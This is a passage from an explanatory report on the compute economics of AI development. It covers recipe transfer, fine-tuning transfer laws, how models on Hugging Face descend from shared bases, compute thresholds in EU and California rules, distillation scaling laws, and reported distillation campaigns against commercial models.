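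The $5.6 million figure is plausible for a final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model of this kind, close to the reported number. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares the $5.6 million with an estimate of $50 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. That comparison is fair only if the GPT-4 estimate also leaves out the cost of research.

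*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a sounder comparison, between two final training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 (30.84 million), on better chips, and performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek's better recipe probably explains part of this gap, but the $5.576 million excludes the compute used to find it.

The DeepSeek-V3 report does not include DeepSeek's research spending. At the three companies in Epoch AI's estimates, final training runs took about 10% to 23% of R&D compute. If the same held for DeepSeek-V3, the total R&D compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because those shares cover all of a company's models, and some of the research behind V3 also served V2 and later models.

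*Olmo 3* cites the DeepSeek number as an example of reducing a model's cost to a single dollar figure. The $2.75 million figure for Olmo 3's own 32-billion-parameter model is limited in a similar way, because it mostly reflects the cost of applying a recipe the team had already chosen.

### When small experiments mislead

All of these savings depend on the recipe still working in the new model. *Tensor Programs V* reports exceptions to its own method. Settings that keep a model from memorizing its training data, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer well, because the right amount depends on how much data there is. One setting for a network's starting values transferred across widths but not reliably across depths. The paper also warns that the settings may not carry over to different data or tasks.

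König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat the problem as one of cause and effect. Let *ψ* be the recipe for the large model, *a* a proposed change and *y* the outcome of interest. The researcher wants to know

effect = E[*y*(*a*) | *ψ*] − E[*y*(∅) | *ψ*],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. A small experiment measures the same difference for a scaled-down recipe, *ψ*′. More small runs make that measurement more precise, but they cannot establish that it also holds for *ψ*. According to König and colleagues, researchers have to check this with further experiments at a larger scale.

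Small training runs have a mixed record of predicting how larger models will perform. König and colleagues cite one case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousand times less compute. Such predictions work best for pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text. They are less reliable for benchmark scores, and developers cannot use small models to predict an ability that appears only above a certain size. Several studies found that predictions stop working when the mix of training data changes. Another found that small models were no longer a good guide to which data to use when other training settings changed.

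The ranking of two recipes can even reverse. Suppose that recipe A has a loss of 4.0 × *C*^−0.05 and recipe B a loss of 4.4 × *C*^−0.06, where *C* is training compute in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP. These numbers are invented:

| Training compute | Loss with A | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.18 | 3.34 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.00 | 1.92 |

B overtakes A at about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. A researcher who only compares small runs will choose the wrong recipe. Fitting a trend to those runs may show that B is catching up, but the researcher still has to assume that the trend continues for several more powers of ten.

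*Rethinking LLM Advancement* distinguishes gains that depend on the amount of compute from gains that do not. For instance, a change that keeps very large runs stable brings little benefit to a small run that would have been stable anyway. Researchers can find and test compute-independent gains in small experiments, but they may overlook compute-dependent ones unless they run larger experiments. The cost of those larger experiments rises with model size, so research doesn't become a negligible expense just because tuning does.

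Checking results can take up most of the compute in automated research. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent about ten weeks developing network designs, with one to two hours of human oversight a day during active phases. The typical experiment lasted about two and a half hours, but most of the project's roughly 2,400 GPU-hours went to larger runs that tested the results on ImageNet, a big collection of labeled photographs. The researchers don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a human.

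Where settings don't transfer at all, developers have to tune each model separately. The repeated post-training runs for Olmo 3 are an example. Its developers explained that the theory is less developed for this stage, particularly for reinforcement learning.

### How long a recipe lasts

A working recipe goes out of date when someone finds a better one. According to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), the Evolved Transformer matched the original Transformer's quality while running about 1.3 times as fast. In 2021, another automated search produced Primer, which was 4.2 times as fast as the original. If these figures held for their model, anyone who kept using the Evolved Transformer needed roughly three times as long to reach the same quality as they would have with Primer.

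Primer is a better design than the Evolved Transformer, but its search used less compute. *Primer* (2021) reports about 1,146 days of computing on a single TPU, compared with 1,360 for the Evolved Transformer, and emissions of 2.06 tons. The amount of compute a search uses is therefore a poor guide to the value of the recipe it produces.

When a recipe has a short useful life, fewer models share the compute spent developing it. Spreading the compute for the Evolved Transformer search over ten years of models, for example, would have assigned too little of it to models from the first two years. But the parts of a recipe become outdated at different rates. DeepSeek-V3 took its attention mechanism from a model released earlier the same year and added a new way of balancing work among its experts, but its basic architecture was still the 2017 Transformer.

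## Reusing a pretrained model through fine-tuning

A developer who reuses a training recipe still has to pay for a full training run. Fine-tuning avoids most of that cost too, because the new model starts from a base model's trained weights instead of random ones.

### What a derived model inherits

The weights of a base model hold what the network learned in pretraining, such as grammar, facts and programming languages. A derived model starts with all of this knowledge and with the base model's architecture and vocabulary. It also inherits the base model's drawbacks, including the running costs of a large network.

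Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining because it uses far fewer tokens. In both stages, training a standard language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the base model was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuning uses 3 billion, fine-tuning takes a thousandth as much compute. Many developers train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the base model unchanged. This saves a lot of memory and storage, but every token still has to pass through the whole base model.

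Each new model also needs its own training examples, some trial runs and testing. The examples can be the hardest part, especially when experts have to write or check them. A natural way to value a base model is therefore by how many of these examples it replaces.

### Pretraining measured in task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this at OpenAI. They trained networks of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained network, they worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred, and it follows a simple formula:

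*T* = *k* × *D*^*α* × *N*^*β*

- *T* is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- *D* is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, also in characters.
- *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- *k* is a constant that depends on the pretraining data and the task.
- *α* reflects how close the pretraining data are to the task. A smaller value means they are closer.
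- *β* reflects how much a larger network helps. It was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining data in the study, so it seems to depend on the architecture and the task.

For pretraining on text, *k* is 19,000 and *α* is 0.18. A network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python then gets

*T* = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters,

or about 475 times the Python it was fine-tuned on. The measured curves for this network show a ratio of about 1,000, so the formula is off by a factor of two here. That is tolerable for a rule that covers four powers of ten in network size and three in data.

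Pretraining helps most when task data are scarce. With ten times as much Python, *T* grows only 1.5-fold and the ratio falls from 475 to 72. What the model is pretrained on also matters. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and *α* fell to 0.096, which makes *T* about 546 million characters in the same example.

These figures measure data, not compute. The pretraining text came to 24 billion characters, or about 170 for every character of Python it replaced in the example. A developer who had 142 million characters of Python and no other task in mind would do better to skip pretraining. Pretraining is worthwhile when that much Python doesn't exist or when many tasks share the pretrained model. Hernandez and colleagues also found fine-tuning more compute-efficient on small datasets, but only by leaving out the compute used for pretraining.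 That comparison is appropriate only for someone who already has a pretrained model.

The formula holds only when the task data amount to a tenth or less of what the network could make use of. With more data than that, pretraining sometimes made results worse. Networks with a million parameters, trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did better without pretraining, perhaps because pretraining had made their weights harder to change. The experiments covered only one task and did not include reinforcement learning.

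### When a longer-trained base is a worse starting point

The 2021 formula has no term for how long the base trained. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) added the number of pretraining steps and used the result to estimate the most that pretraining could contribute to a task if it went on forever. Where that limit is low, every derived model needs plenty of its own data, no matter how long the base trains.

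More pretraining can even make the fine-tuned model worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version. On general benchmarks, it scored about the same as a version with half as much pretraining.

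Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights. They pretrained small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The same noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the improvement in the base model, and this happened sooner when the noise was larger. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Smaller updates reduce the damage but also limit how much the model can learn.

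How far this applies to larger models is uncertain. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the effect began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has nearly 1,900. Nobody has shown that this ratio determines when the effect begins, but if it does, some popular base models are not far from that point.

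The finding suggests that more pretraining compute doesn't improve a base model for every user. The last part of a pretraining run can help people who use the model directly but hurt some of those who fine-tune it. A developer can address this by also releasing intermediate versions, at almost no extra cost.

### How many models share a base

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share model files. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the 1.86 million models on the site. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned models and 13 were quantizations, copies that store the same weights with less precision to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants.

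The largest family by far is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Estimates of its size differ widely:

| Date | Qwen derivatives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | more than 113,000 | Hugging Face's count |
| March 2026 | more than 200,000 | the same, plus every model tagged "Qwen" |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face's count |
| August 2026 | more than 300,000 | Alibaba's claim |

The March figures are from Hugging Face (2026). TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared Hugging Face's August count with Alibaba's, which Fortune (2026) says the company gave in an emailed statement. Hugging Face's count is better for models on its own site, but it misses those that companies keep private or share elsewhere. According to the same August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 a day.

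None of these figures is the number of models that share one pretraining run. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, so 151,448 derivatives come to about 330 per release. That average includes both separately pretrained base models and releases that Alibaba derived from them. For this reason, Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen models of different sizes as different families. Their family trees also leave out every descendant whose uploader didn't name the parent model.

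Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, classified how scientific papers used 1,942 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can serve many purposes. They estimated that 47,900 papers published in 2023 used such a model and 19,800 customized one, by fine-tuning or similar methods. In 2024, 1.4% of all publications did either. Counting citations instead would have overstated use by 141%, because many papers cite a model only as background.

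### Why a few bases have most of the descendants

A developer who wants to fine-tune a model can usually choose any open base for free, so they have little reason to use the second best. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) suggests that a small lead in performance can therefore produce a large lead in adoption. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share for Meta's Llama models reached 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These figures exclude converted copies and models with five or fewer downloads.

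Developers choose Qwen as a base for more than its performance. It comes in many sizes, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report, also mentions regular releases and a permissive license. A popular base also attracts tools and tutorials, which make it easier for other developers to choose it. Companies with large budgets reuse bases too. According to the same summary, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese ones.

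The leading open model can change quickly, as it did when Qwen overtook Llama. Hugging Face puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks. Scientists keep using models for much longer. In most of the fields Trišović and colleagues studied, the average model was four to six years old when a paper using it came out. AlphaFold 2 accounted for 65% of adoptions in chemistry. A base model can therefore keep gaining users for years after most developers have moved to a newer one, and any division of its cost made in the first few months would have to change.

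### What uploads and downloads leave out

Many uploads involve no training. The AI Wire reports 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. These conversions make up almost a fifth of the 151,448 derivatives, if that total includes them. Conversions can be very useful, but they take negligible compute and add no abilities.

Most uploaded models also have few users. By August 2026, 85.6% of the site's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 downloads. Dividing the compute used to develop a base model equally among its descendants would assign most of it to models that hardly anyone runs. The earlier case of two companies using one recipe had the same problem with equal shares, on a much smaller scale.

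Downloads are a slightly better sign of use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that automated software tests repeatedly download old models that few people still use. To reduce this effect, they counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses only downloads within a year of a model's release. Undercounting is harder to correct, because a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it for millions of customers.

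A download of a derived model can be credited to its maker or to the maker of the base model. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each for different analyses. The choice matters because three groups that mainly repackage other people's models received more than 22% of recent downloads. Neither choice measures how much worse off the user would have been with the next best base. Many Qwen users may have been only slightly worse off, which would make the benefit to them of Qwen in particular small even if the benefit of having some base is enormous.

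### When reinforcement learning takes a larger share

Sharing a base model saves a lot of compute only if pretraining accounts for most of the compute that goes into a model. This was true of nearly all language models until late 2024, because pretraining typically took 100 times as much compute as everything after it. Pretraining's share fell with reasoning models, as developers found that more reinforcement learning could replace a large amount of pretraining.

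Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the most prominent case. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet outperformed it on tasks such as coding. To illustrate why, the article uses round numbers and supposes that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With newer post-training methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The dollar amounts are also uncertain, since Epoch AI later estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 at about $390 million.

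OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for experiments, and that reinforcement learning on a larger model would have needed more of all three. Competitors were also pressing OpenAI to release something soon. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only final training runs. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total.

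The effect on sharing is easy to calculate. With *F* now standing for the cost of the base, *n* models that share it save the following fraction of what they would cost separately:

(*n* − 1)/*n* × *F*/(*F* + *v*).

The saving cannot exceed the base model's share of the cost of a single model, however many models there are. The table applies this limit to five models, with amounts in millions of dollars. The first two rows use Epoch AI's round numbers, and the last shows the result if post-training then grows tenfold.

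| Base | Post-training per model | Five models, separate bases | Five models, one base | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 1,010 | 210 | 79% |
| 20 | 2 | 110 | 30 | 73% |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 120 | 40% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months. It expected this growth to slow within about a year, because post-training would by then be so large that tripling it would nearly triple the whole compute budget.

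Several models can share the cost of reinforcement learning unless each needs its own. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on a base and $20 million on training it to reason, then makes five specialized models from the result for $2 million each. The total is $50 million, which is 76% less than the $210 million that five separate efforts would cost. Olmo 3 did this on a small scale by keeping a round of reasoning examples in the base for both of its models. A company can also continue training last year's model to make this year's, so that the two share the full cost of the older model.

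### Two ways to count a derived model's compute

A derived model has two defensible compute figures. The cumulative count includes all the compute used to produce its weights, from the start of pretraining, while the incremental count includes only the compute its own developer added. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the cumulative count is 1,128,040 GPU-hours and the incremental count is 7,128 GPU-hours.

The cumulative count is a better guide to what a model can do, since a model with a week of fine-tuning still has the abilities that months of pretraining gave it. But adding cumulative counts together overstates the total compute, because the sum includes a shared base once for every model built on it. Instruct and Think come to 2,345,513 GPU-hours together, although the final runs took only 1,224,601, because their base is counted twice. If 330 models each add 1% to the compute of their shared base,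 their cumulative counts add up to 333 times the base, while the real total is 4.3 times. An estimate of the whole field's compute therefore has to count each base once, as Denain and Wu did for single companies.

In Epoch AI's database of AI models, the main compute figure for a fine-tuned model covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. Separate fields name the base model and give the compute for fine-tuning alone. It is not always clear which compute belongs in the total. For example, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data.

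The European Union uses both counts. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the increment to decide who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one, with the legal duties this brings, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Developers often keep that figure secret, so the guidelines provide substitute thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

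Ordinary fine-tuning almost never uses close to a third of the original model's compute. Think's 8.6% and Instruct's 0.6% would both be well below that threshold. Large-scale reinforcement learning could cross it, and in the last row of the table above, post-training uses as much compute as the base model. The rule also applies to each modification separately, so three companies could in turn each add 30% of the original's compute without any of them crossing the threshold, though together they would have nearly doubled the total.

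California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most capable models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. To count as a frontier developer, a developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train the model. A startup that uses 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would therefore have a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

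## Distilling one teacher into many students

A fine-tuned model takes as much compute to run as its base model, but a distilled student can be much smaller than its teacher. Many students can learn from the same teacher, so the teacher has to be trained only once. The teacher also has to run to produce its outputs, and it has to do this again for each student unless they can use the same outputs.

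### What the student learns from

In ordinary pretraining, the target is the next token in the text. If a text reads "the cat sat on the mat", the last target is "mat", and the network gets no signal that "sofa" would have been a reasonable guess. In distillation pretraining, a teacher processes the same text and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 60% to "mat" and 20% to "sofa". The student learns to match these probabilities.

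Researchers disagree about why distillation helps, and it doesn't always help. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes distillation as increasingly common in the pretraining of the best small language models, but at least one group found that its distilled models were worse than ordinary ones.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared the two methods at equal compute. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they did the reverse. A version of the scaling rules from *Tensor Programs V* let them use one learning rate across model sizes. Using 697 distillation results, they fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

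### Four ways to charge for the teacher

The cost of a student depends on how much of the teacher's compute the developer includes. Let *F*(*N*) be the compute a network with *N* parameters needs to process one token. Training on a token takes about three times as much, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. The total is then

*C* = 3*F*(*N*ₛ)*D*ₛ + *a* × *F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₛ + *b* × 3*F*(*N*ₜ)*D*ₜ.

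- *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher.
- *D*ₛ and *D*ₜ are the numbers of tokens they train on.
- *a* is 1 if the total includes producing the student's training targets, and 0 if not.
- *b* is 1 if the total includes the teacher's pretraining, and 0 if not.

*F*(*N*) is roughly 2*N*, which gives the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training. Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact expression because this approximation is inaccurate for small models that process long texts.

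Suppose a teacher with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, and a student with 1 billion parameters trains on another 200 billion. By the rough rule, training the student takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, producing its targets takes 4 × 10²¹, and pretraining the teacher took 12 × 10²¹. The same student can therefore cost anywhere from 1.2 to 17.2 × 10²¹ FLOP:

| What the student is charged for | *a* | *b* | When this makes sense | Cost in the example (10²¹ FLOP) |
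|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 0 | 0 | The teacher and its stored targets already exist | 1.2 |
| Its training and the targets | 1 | 0 | The teacher exists, but the targets don't | 5.2 |
| Its training and the teacher's pretraining | 0 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher and stores its targets for many students | 13.2 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | The developer trains a teacher for one student | 17.2 |

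The choice also affects which teacher is best. If only the student's training counts toward the budget, a developer can put the whole budget into it and pick whichever teacher suits the student, regardless of the teacher's size.

If the compute total includes producing the teacher's targets but not pretraining the teacher, a small teacher with very long training is best. Every token the student sees passes through the teacher, so a larger teacher uses more compute per token, while longer pretraining adds nothing to this total. In the calculations by Busbridge and colleagues, the best teacher always trained on the largest amount of text they allowed, 10¹⁷ tokens. That much text isn't available, so the result supports training the teacher for longer but isn't a practical recipe. As the compute budget grows, a larger share should go to producing targets.

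If the compute budget includes pretraining the teacher but not generating its targets, the best teacher has the lowest loss for its training compute, which means training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. The teacher's share of the budget shrinks as the budget grows, because a moderately better teacher is enough for a student that trains for much longer.

When everything counts, the best division depends on the size of the student and the budget:

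| Student | Budget of about 10²¹ FLOP | Budget of about 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion parameters | Mostly teacher pretraining | Half student training and half targets, with little for teacher pretraining |
| About 10 billion parameters or more | Mostly student training | Equal parts student training, targets and teacher pretraining |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation. Even training the study's largest model on the largest amount of text would take less than 4 × 10²² FLOP.

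### When distillation beats ordinary pretraining

If the teacher already exists, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary pretraining for the same compute, but only up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. Above that budget, ordinary pretraining does as well as distillation from a teacher ideally matched to the student, and better than distillation from any other teacher. Distillation helps a network reach a good solution sooner, but it doesn't enlarge the set of solutions that a network of that size can represent.

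If the developer must first train a teacher and wants only one student, ordinary pretraining is better. The two methods perform about equally at very large budgets, but the fitted formulas showed no advantage to training a teacher for a single student at any budget.

Busbridge and colleagues also estimate that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters of the compute of ordinary pretraining, and that distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 takes about half. They label these figures as counting all the compute, but this is probably a slip, because they write in the preceding paragraph that distillation always takes more compute than ordinary pretraining in that case. The figures make sense only if they leave out the teacher's pretraining.

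### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

A developer might expect the strongest available teacher to be the best choice for every student. In the experiments, a better teacher improved the student up to a point and then made it worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. The fitted formula has the form

*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *G* × (*A*/*N*ₛ^*α* + *B*/*D*ₛ^*β*)^*γ*,

where *L*ₛ is the student's loss and *L*ₜ the teacher's. *A*, *B*, *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants, and the part after the plus sign represents how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The factor *G* grows as the teacher gets better, especially compared with what the student could have achieved through ordinary pretraining. An improvement in the teacher therefore lowers *L*ₜ but makes the teacher harder to imitate, and eventually the second effect is larger. The teacher's size and training data matter only through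 their effect on *L*ₜ.

A simplified version of an example in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer has four components, each of size 1, and the squares of a model's weights can add up to at most 1. The student can represent only the first component. A teacher with the same limitation gives that component a weight of 1, which the student copies. Both are then at a distance of √3, or about 1.73, from the right answer. A better teacher can represent all four components and gives each a weight of 0.5, which reduces its own distance to 1. But fitting the other three components leaves less weight for the first, which is the only one the student can copy, so the student's distance rises to √(0.25 + 3), or about 1.80.

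Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks on an artificial task, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they trained a teacher of fixed size on more data.

The capacity gap limits which students can share a teacher. Students of similar size can use the same one, but the ideal teacher for a 30-billion-parameter student may be too strong for a 1-billion-parameter student. A company that wants models of very different sizes may have to train several teachers or accept worse results for some students.

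### How many students a teacher needs

Let *T* be the cost of the teacher, *S* the cost of training one model in the ordinary way, and *d* the cost of distilling a student that performs equally well. Distilling *n* students costs *T* + *nd*, while training them separately costs *nS*. The two are equal when *T* = *n*(*S* − *d*), so the break-even number is

*n* = *T*/(*S* − *d*),

the cost of the teacher divided by the saving per student.

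If the teacher costs 100, ordinary training 30 and distillation 10, each student saves 20 and the developer breaks even at five students:

| Students | Ordinary training | Teacher plus distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 150 |
| 6 | 180 | 160 |
| 20 | 600 | 300 |

The saving can never exceed two thirds in this example, since distilling each student still takes 10 units of compute. If *d* is as large as *S*, no number of students will make up for the compute used to train the teacher. According to Busbridge and colleagues, *d* gets this large when a developer wants a student close to the best performance possible for its size.

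The formula also shows that distillation needs fewer students to save compute if they can share targets. Suppose a set of targets takes 5 units of compute to produce. If every student uses the same set, it adds 5 to the teacher's compute, and the developer needs six students to save compute overall. If each student needs a new set, it adds 5 to *d*, and the developer needs seven.

The difference is much greater with a large teacher. By the rough rule, producing targets takes *N*ₜ/(3*N*ₛ) times as much compute as training the student on them. For the 10-billion-parameter teacher and 1-billion-parameter student, the ratio is 3.3. Suppose distillation halves the student's own training compute, from 2.4 to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. With stored targets, the teacher and targets together take 16 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the developer saves compute overall from the fourteenth student on. With new targets for each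 student, distillation takes 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per student, more than twice as much as ordinary training, so it never saves compute. With training compute halved, new targets for each student save compute only if the teacher is less than three times the student's size.

Storing the targets also takes a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full targets for 200 billion tokens of text would fill 40 petabytes. Keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each position, at six bytes each, reduces this to 120 terabytes. Cutting the targets too far does harm, however. When Busbridge and colleagues tested shortened targets, a student that learned only the teacher's most likely token became overconfident.

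Developers often don't need to reach the break-even number, because they want the teacher for its own sake. If a company has already trained a large model for its customers, *T* is spent and even the first student can save compute. *T* then counts toward the student's stand-alone cost but not its marginal cost.

### From prediction loss to particular skills

Busbridge and colleagues ran all their experiments on one collection of English web text and measured how well models predict it. Most of the models scored close to chance on harder tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the results are little help in estimating how many students would justify training a teacher with those skills. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning after pretraining.

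Some evidence suggests that the benefit of distillation depends on the skill. In experiments with a fixed teacher, *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that distillation improved question answering, while losses on mathematics and code changed little. The effect on question answering reversed when the students trained on the same data many times, and also on other sets of questions. A single average loss can hide such differences, and a teacher may be worth its compute on one task but not on another.

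### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

Distillation also lets students learn to reason from a teacher's written solutions instead of repeating its reinforcement learning. In the best-known example, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1, from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). It then fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on one set of 800,000 examples.

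R1's post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. Only 5,000 of those hours went to creating fine-tuning data. Divided equally among the six students, the cost of the teacher depends heavily on what one counts:

| Shared cost included | GPU-hours per student |
|---|---|
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 833 |
| All of R1's post-training | 24,500 |
| R1's post-training and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining | about 469,000 |

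The lowest figure is closest to the marginal cost, since DeepSeek wanted R1 anyway. None of the figures includes the students' own fine-tuning or the pretraining of the Qwen and Llama models. Assigning all of R1's cost to the students would be too much, because R1 was also a major product and its users should cover part of that cost.

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that the distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest students beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding tasks. These results don't contradict Busbridge and colleagues, because the students were already pretrained and DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a small model, not with ordinary pretraining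 on the same total budget. More reinforcement learning, or better settings for it, might also have narrowed the gap.

### One expert for a whole family of models

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher rates each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. The researchers used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They first trained a model of each size on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used each of these experts to teach students of all five sizes, making 25 teacher-student pairs.

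When teacher and student were the same size, the student came within half a percentage point of the result from direct reinforcement learning. Distillation can therefore transfer nearly all of the gain, but it saves no compute if the developer must first train a teacher of every size.

Developers can save compute by training one small expert and using it to teach all the larger models. Students always outperformed teachers smaller than themselves, so an old model can also teach its larger successor. But a small teacher limits the result. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher its own size, so the developer gives up about ten percentage points to avoid the most compute-intensive reinforcement learning. Passing the skill up through models of increasing size always gave worse results than having the smallest expert teach the student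 directly.

The capacity gap appeared here too. The smallest student scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Bao and colleagues ran each pair only once, so part of this difference could be due to chance, but the trend matches the pretraining experiments.

The two studies' findings differ on what makes a good teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss matters, while Bao and colleagues found that the smaller of two teachers with the same score teaches better. The studies used different tasks and methods, so both findings may be right. The newer result is more relevant to a developer of reasoning models, though it covers only one model family and one subject.

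### Students of another company's model

A company can also train a student on the answers of a competitor's commercial model. It pays for the answers, or obtains them by fraud, but doesn't pay to train the teacher, so *T* is zero in the break-even formula. Distillation then saves money from the first student if the answers and the student's training together cost less than the alternative.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, in violation of Anthropic's terms. One of the companies, MiniMax, accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, mainly on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a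 new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic based its accusation on internet addresses, account data and the timing of MiniMax's product plans. The evidence is detailed, but it comes from a competitor that also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. People also dispute where standard industry practice begins, a question Fortune has reported on. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method and says leading developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

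US agencies later made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including MiniMax, and describes distillation as central to their strategy. It also alleges that DeepSeek used American models to train V3 and R1. If that is correct, R1 was itself partly distilled from other models, and the $294,000 for its post-training does not include the cost of those models.

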